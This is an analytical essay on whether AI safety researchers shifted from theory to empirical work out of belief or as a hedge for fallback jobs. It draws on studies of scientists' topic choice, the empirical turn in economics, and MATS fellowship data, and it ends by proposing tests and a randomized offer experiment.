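A graduate who plans to learn engineering first and move to theory later needs to know how hard it is to change direction. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied this using calls for proposals in which the US National Institutes of Health offered money for research on particular topics. He estimated how much scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money available and on how closely the topic matched their earlier work.

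Scientists' choice of topic depended much less on money than on how similar the topic was to their existing work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. According to an early draft of Myers's study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder would have to offer four times as much, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to move by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference.

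That figure is weak evidence about a graduate's first choice. Many of the scientists who apply to the National Institutes of Health already have a laboratory, equipment and staff suited to their present topic, and the million dollars would pay for research. A graduate with two years of interpretability experience could change subject much more easily. By her third job, though, she might have a team, a reputation and half-finished projects. If she becomes as hard to move to a new topic as Myers's biomedical scientists, a small hedge at the start of her career could determine what she works on for decades.

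Researchers who do move tend to produce less successful work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far new papers and patents were from their creators' earlier work. It analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015, according to Nature Asia. The further researchers moved, the harder their papers were to publish, the fewer citations those papers received, and the less likely they were to be among the 5% most cited. The pattern held at different career stages and in different fields.

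Researchers may change direction because their earlier work was going badly, and their next papers might then have been weak whatever they studied. The COVID-19 pandemic partly answers this objection because it also gave successful researchers a reason to move. Papers on COVID-19 had more impact than usual, but the impact was much lower for researchers who came from more distant subjects. A reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of changing direction. The reviewer also suggested other explanations, including changes in what journals prefer.

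The penalty for starting theory late makes it riskier for the graduate to build skills first. In the earlier example, she valued theory at $100,000 a year more than experiments, and starting with engineering was worthwhile if her chance of later moving to theory was above about a third. If the late start made her theoretical work worth $20,000 a year less, she would need a chance above about 45%.

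The penalty would depend on how far she moved. Small changes are a normal part of research. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* found, from interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, that projects often change direction between grant and publication. Someone who has trained neural networks could probably take up singular learning theory, which studies such networks mathematically, without losing much. Proving theorems about idealised agents would take her further from what she knows.

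### Industry's pull on AI research

AI companies may also have influenced which topics AI researchers study. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Klinger and colleagues, measured the variety of topics in AI preprints. Variety grew at first, as researchers developed deep learning and applied it in new settings, then levelled off and may have begun to fall. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and public bodies, concentrating on areas such as language, computer vision and information retrieval.

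Elite American universities that often worked with companies also had fairly narrow research profiles. Smaller institutions may have helped to keep the field varied.

This study is the closest to AI safety in subject, but it shows the least about motives. Students at those universities might have chosen topics that would get them company jobs, their professors might have needed companies' money and computers, or the companies might have sought out universities that already shared their interests. Only the students' choice of topics could be a career hedge, and it wouldn't be one if company jobs were their first choice.

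The timing is also inconclusive. Companies presumably wanted more deep-learning researchers throughout the period, yet variety first rose and then stalled, so demand can't be the whole explanation. The study also came out two years before ChatGPT. ML skills have become more valuable since then, so any pull from industry could have grown considerably.

### How economics turned from theory to data

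Economics also moved from theory toward data, and much of this shift came before large technology companies could have been hiring economists. In *Economic Research Evolves*, Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017) used machine learning to classify 134,892 papers, published in 80 journals between 1980 and 2015, as theory, empirical work or econometrics (the study of statistical methods for economics). A paper counted as empirical if it used data to estimate something of economic interest.

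When influential journals are given more weight, empirical work made up about a third of research in the early to mid-1980s, then rose steadily from around 1985 to more than 55%. When every paper counts equally, its share stayed at about 50% until 1995 and then rose to a little over 60%.

Amazon and Google, which now employ many economists, were founded in 1994 and 1998. If the weighted share rose in a straight line from 1985 to 2015, 30% of the increase had happened by Amazon's founding and 43% by Google's. New companies also take years to grow large enough to hire many economists. If such hiring became important only around 2005, two-thirds of the increase had already happened by then.

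The unweighted measure fits an explanation based on technology jobs better, since it began rising a year after Amazon was founded. But if it rose steadily, half of that rise would also have happened by 2005. The difference between the two measures suggests that leading journals turned to data about ten years before the profession as a whole. Professors who publish in those journals usually have little need for a fallback, so outside options probably don't explain the early part of the shift. Cheaper computers and better statistical methods are more plausible explanations.

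Citations don't explain the early shift well either. When the shift began, empirical papers received fewer citations than theoretical papers in the same field and journal, and they caught up only in the late 1980s.

Economists who work with data could have found jobs in banks, government departments and consulting firms long before Amazon existed, so the history of technology hiring can't rule out every kind of outside job as a cause of the increase. But those jobs could explain the increase only if they became more attractive, relative to the jobs open to theorists, at about the time it began.

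Most of the shift toward empirical work in economics happened within its branches. Labour economics was already mostly empirical in the early 1980s and is now more than 90% empirical, and the empirical share of macroeconomics has grown by over half. Economists kept studying wages and recessions but used more data. Some AI safety researchers have done much the same, including Evan Hubinger, who moved from theory to experiments on how alignment fails.

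Economics became much more empirical without help from technology companies, so the empirical shift in AI safety is not in itself evidence of hedging. But economics shifted much more slowly and less completely. After three decades, theory and econometrics still accounted for almost 40% of economics papers, while agent foundations has fallen to a tiny share of AI safety in about ten years.

Rapid growth probably explains part of the difference, because newcomers can change a small field's make-up much faster than they can change an old field full of established professors. Tenure may explain some of the rest, because a tenured economic theorist can keep writing theory after it goes out of fashion and never need another job. Most alignment theorists live on short grants, so a fallback job could matter more to them than it did to the economists.

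## Tests that separate hedging from belief

Researchers could have shifted toward experiments because their beliefs changed or because they were hedging, but these explanations lead to different predictions about who chooses theory, who leaves the field, and what newcomers do when the available jobs change.

### Who chooses theory

If fallback jobs influence what researchers work on, theorists should often be people with a secure post or skills that other employers want, because they risk little by proving theorems. If researchers choose their work based on belief, theorists should be the people who found the arguments for theory convincing, whatever other jobs they could get.

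Some theorists had something to fall back on, including Christiano, Hilton and the professors who won Alignment Project grants. But funders like to back people with a track record, so professors would win many theory grants even if nobody hedged. Others chose theory with little to fall back on, including the former MIRI researcher who returned to it without funding. These are too few careers to show which kind of theorist is more common.

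Fellowship applications provide a larger sample. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and could tick any number of research tracks. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,683 of them ticked the empirical track and 687, or 31%, ticked theory. Few people with a secure research post apply for a twelve-week fellowship, so interest in theory evidently isn't limited to people whose jobs protect them from the career risk.

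Ticking a box takes almost no effort, though. At least 167 people must have ticked both tracks, because the two totals add up to more than the number of applicants. If only one in five of the people who ticked theory were serious about doing it, they would make up about 6% of applicants, no more than the highest estimate of theory's share of technical staff.

Mathematical ability also makes this test harder to interpret, because interpretability mentors want mathematicians too. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher roughly tripled the odds that an interpretability group would rank an applicant, with other scores held constant. The same increase in the ML engineering score raised the odds by only about a quarter. A mathematician may therefore end up in interpretability because mentors there valued her most.

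MATS could run a better version of the test with data it already has, since it scores empirical applicants separately on mathematics and ML engineering. If applicants are hedging, then among those with the same mathematics score, the better engineers should be more likely to tick theory too, because they already have a fallback. If applicants are following their tastes, the better engineers should be less likely to tick it, because people who have become good engineers usually enjoy engineering.

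### How many people leave for capabilities work

If people join safety research to learn machine learning, we might expect many to leave for better-paid capabilities work, whereas most would probably refuse such jobs if they join because they think advanced AI is dangerous.

Early figures suggested that very few people left safety research. In 2024 MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programmes, and only one (1.4%) was working on capabilities. Two who replied later also described their work that way. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment, and the third worked with start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

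In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including some in governance. He estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. This was a quick estimate from LinkedIn profiles, and some of the 30 may have jobs unrelated to capabilities.

The latest MATS figure is higher. Someone writing on behalf of MATS in the 2026 comments on grantmaker Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* said its career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. MATS also says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% work on capabilities.

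Nonresponse to the earlier survey may explain some of the apparent rise from 1.4%. About 85 alumni did not reply, and those who had left for capabilities work had a reason to ignore a safety programme's questions. If 15 of the 85 had taken such jobs, the true figure was already 10% in 2024.

The rate at which experimenters leave safety research for capabilities jobs is weak evidence about hedging, whether it is high or low. A fallback can influence people who never use it, and a good offer can attract someone who never considered a fallback. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15% of experimenters leave safety research and two-thirds of those take capabilities jobs. The resulting 10% exit rate is compatible with all of the experimenters having originally chosen experiments for the fallback, or with none of them having done so.

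Exits can also be rare because the fallback turns out to be worse than people hoped. MATS followed up with 18 fellows five months after a four-month extension of its programme in 2024. Three had no job and one was building skills in industry. MATS found no clear case of a fellow carrying out a plan to join a leading AI company, though one had taken a technical job outside safety at one. In an earlier survey of 16 fellows, at least 60% had worried about whether they were technically ready, and some mentioned the three to five years of engineering experience that leading companies wanted.

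MATS said limited backup plans were a common reason fellows ended up without work. This is mild evidence against hedging, since a fellow who chose her subject for the fallback it offered would presumably have planned how to use it. But only three fellows were unemployed, and the others may have planned better.

In the 2024 alumni survey, a fellow who was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic gave several reasons to do with safety, then added "build career capital, savings, etc." Another respondent, however, thought they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old ML job, and for someone like that the best hedge would have been to stay out of safety research.

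### Why governance grew

Governance work teaches little machine learning, so it should have had trouble attracting newcomers if they mainly wanted ML skills to fall back on. If people choose the work they think matters, governance work should have grown once governments and the public began to take AI seriously. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that non-technical staff increased faster than technical staff, which fits the second explanation.

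A defender of the hedging explanation could reply that governance also has good fallback jobs, but that gives up the premise that experimental work offers better ones. They could also reply that only applied policy work grew, but that can't be tested with the headcounts.

Comparing governance with agent foundations is more informative. Neither prepares people for ML engineering, yet governance employs hundreds and the listed organisations in agent foundations employ eight. A lack of interest in theory probably doesn't explain the difference, since more people at MATS in summer 2026 ticked theory than policy and strategy (445) or technical governance (373). Those figures probably understate interest in governance, because MATS is best known for technical research and people who want to do policy can apply to GovAI and elsewhere.

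However, governance gained employers in 2023 and 2024, when Britain, the United States and the European Union all set up official AI bodies. Theorists got nothing on that scale. The comparison suggests that the number of jobs available matters a great deal, but it can't completely rule out that fallback jobs matter too, because each new governance employer is also a fallback for people who work at the others.

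### Whether applicants came when theory posts opened

If people have avoided theory only because there were too few positions, new funding should bring in many applicants. If they have avoided it because it leads to few other jobs, short fellowships should attract few people, while long grants and grants for people with permanent jobs should attract more. If they think theory is unimportant, the terms of the funding should make little difference.

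The first small programmes at Dovetail and Iliad drew few applicants and the Alignment Project drew hundreds, as we would expect if researchers were hedging. But large grants from a government institute would probably attract more people than small grants from little-known groups even if no one were hedging.

The 687 people who selected theory when applying to MATS are harder to reconcile with a strong hedging motive, because the fellowship is short and comes with no promise of a job. But employers may value the MATS name. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 30 said the programme had helped by strengthening their CV, almost as many as the 32 who named research or technical skill. Most respondents were successful alumni, and the survey doesn't show which employers were impressed. Still, someone who wanted a fallback could reasonably apply to do theory at MATS but not at Dovetail.

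MATS also seems to have had more suitable theorists than places for them. Its mentor groups ranked 75 applicants who had ticked the theory track, and 36 of them (48%) received offers. They also ranked 147 who had ticked the empirical track, and 107 of them (73%) received offers. The other ranked applicants went on a waiting list. Applicants who ticked both tracks count in both figures, and some of the 36 offers may have been for experimental projects, which would mean even fewer places for theorists.

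The small programmes had few applicants per place, so the theory posts in short supply are probably those with a well-known mentor or institution. These posts offer better training, a better chance of another safety job and a better fallback, so their popularity can't show which benefit attracts applicants.

### Whether interest in theory rose as junior engineering lost value

AI systems now do much of the routine programming that once made ML experience a good fallback. If newcomers were choosing experimental work to have that fallback, more of them should now consider theory. The increase should be largest among people who can't yet program, because they had the most to gain from learning. If beliefs drive the choice, interest in theory should follow the arguments about which research matters and depend little on the market for junior engineers.

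It is too early to tell hedging from belief. Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally, so the 31% of applicants who ticked theory is a baseline for later years but can't show a trend. Iliad's expansion and the large theory conference in Berkeley show that theory has become more active, but new funding could explain that.

With about 2,200 applicants in each later round, theory's share would have to change by about four percentage points for MATS to have a good chance of distinguishing the change from noise. The rough calculations based on Wiswall and Zafar's study of students suggested that removing the whole fallback gap would raise theory's share by between one and nine points. MATS would probably notice an effect near the top of that range and miss one near the bottom.

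Even a clear rise would have more than one explanation. As AI takes over experiments, it may also change people's beliefs by convincing them that human effort is more useful on conceptual questions. Automation also threatens the theorist's fallback. One commenter on Asya's essay guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. Anyone who believes that has little career reason to prefer either kind of research.

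The applications also need to be compared with the projects mentors offer. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered at four programmes and sorts them by theme. Repeating this every year would show whether mentors moved toward theory before applicants did.

### Why "how much" has several answers

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about how much the hedge explains, because they may be asking different questions. In an example where all the numbers are invented, 100 people enter the field.

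Of the 100 people, 80 think experiments matter more, and they go into empirical work. The other 20 think theory matters more, but only eight of them do it. The remaining 12 go into empirical work anyway: four because they can't find a theory post, four because they try theory and make no progress, and four because they want the better fallback. That leaves 92 people in empirical work and eight in theory.

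| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many empirical researchers are there because of the fallback? | 4 of 92, or 4% |
| How many of those who act against their belief do so because of the fallback? | 4 of 12, or 33% |
| How much bigger would theory be if nobody cared about the fallback? | 12 people and not 8, or 50% bigger |

All three answers are correct. The first explains why the field is mostly experimental, and shows that belief accounts for nearly all of it. The last is more useful to someone who runs a theory group, because four more colleagues would make a big difference to a group of eight.

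The last answer holds only if theory has room for four more people. If there were only eight posts, removing the hedge would add four unsuccessful applicants and no theorists. The causes can also overlap. Suppose two of the four who found no post would have turned one down because of their fallback. Creating enough posts would bring in two people and removing the hedge would bring in four, but doing both would bring in eight. The effect of the hedge therefore depends on what else changes, and the separate effects need not add up to the total.

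Motivated belief could increase the hedge's effect without anyone noticing. If four of the 80 researchers who favour experiments came to that view because it suited their careers, the hedge accounts for eight of the 92 empirical researchers. Without the hedge, 16 people would work on theory if there were enough posts.

### An experiment with job offers

The most direct way to measure the hedge is to change the fallback and keep everything else the same. A fellowship could start with applicants whom both a theory mentor and an empirical mentor want to hire. Before seeing any offers, each applicant would say privately which kind of work she thinks matters more, by how much, and what job she would expect to get after two years of each.

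Everyone would then receive the same offer of a two-year empirical post and an offer of a theory post at the same salary. A lottery would decide which of three versions of the theory post each person got:

1. an ordinary two-year post;
2. the same post with a guaranteed engineering job afterwards, at the pay an empirical researcher could expect if she left the field;
3. a longer theory post that costs the funder as much as the guarantee, with no engineering job.

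If more people accepted the second version than the first, the fallback would have changed their choice. The third version would show whether they respond as strongly to security within the field. If people are hedging, the guarantee should increase acceptance most among those who think theory matters more but have few engineering skills. If only beliefs matter, people should accept all three versions about equally often.

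A commenter on Asya's essay proposed something similar for people who leave good jobs to start organisations that help the field grow. If they failed and couldn't find another decent job, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years. The commenter expected funders to pay out little, because most capable people overestimate how hard it would be to return to their old kind of work.

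That guarantee of at most $60,000 a year would be too small to affect the mathematics graduate's choice, because in the earlier model she could already earn $120,000 a year after theory work and $300,000 after experimental work. The experiment needs a company willing to guarantee her an engineering job, or a funder willing to make up the $180,000 annual difference. If there is a 30% chance that she would need the guarantee, the expected cost is $54,000 for each year of cover.

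*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) found that none of 17 programmes had published a comparison group. A commenter then suggested that MATS admit some of its best applicants by lottery. A MATS representative replied that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Randomising the terms of offers, rather than who receives them, would avoid both problems, because mentors would still choose their fellows and the organisers would know within weeks who had accepted. Some people would get a better offer by luck, which seems fair enough if the programme tells everyone in advance.

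A bigger difficulty is finding enough people. If the guarantee raised acceptance of theory posts from 30% to 50%, the study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a rise from 30% to 35%, it would need about 1,400 in each group. In summer 2026, MATS made only 36 offers to people who had ticked theory, so several programmes would have to work together for years to detect even a large effect.

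A survey could reach many more people. Programmes could ask every applicant to choose between imaginary posts with randomly varied pay, length and fallback jobs, much as Myers and Tham did with academics and grants. Mentors should not see the answers, or applicants will try to look committed. People may be more willing to take risks in a survey than with a real offer, but even a small lottery with real posts would give some idea of the difference.

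To answer a related question more cheaply, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people whom a programme narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected. The two groups are probably quite similar, because application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three MATS cohorts. Applied to theory places, the comparison would show how getting a post affects a career. If most people who narrowly missed a theory place were running experiments 18 months later, while most of those who got one were still doing theory, the shortage of posts would be a major cause of the shift to experiments. If both groups had moved to experiments, researchers could ask those who gave up a theory post whether they left because they had made no progress or because they were worried about their next job. Programmes could do this with applicants from past years, who made their choices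 when junior engineers were still in demand.
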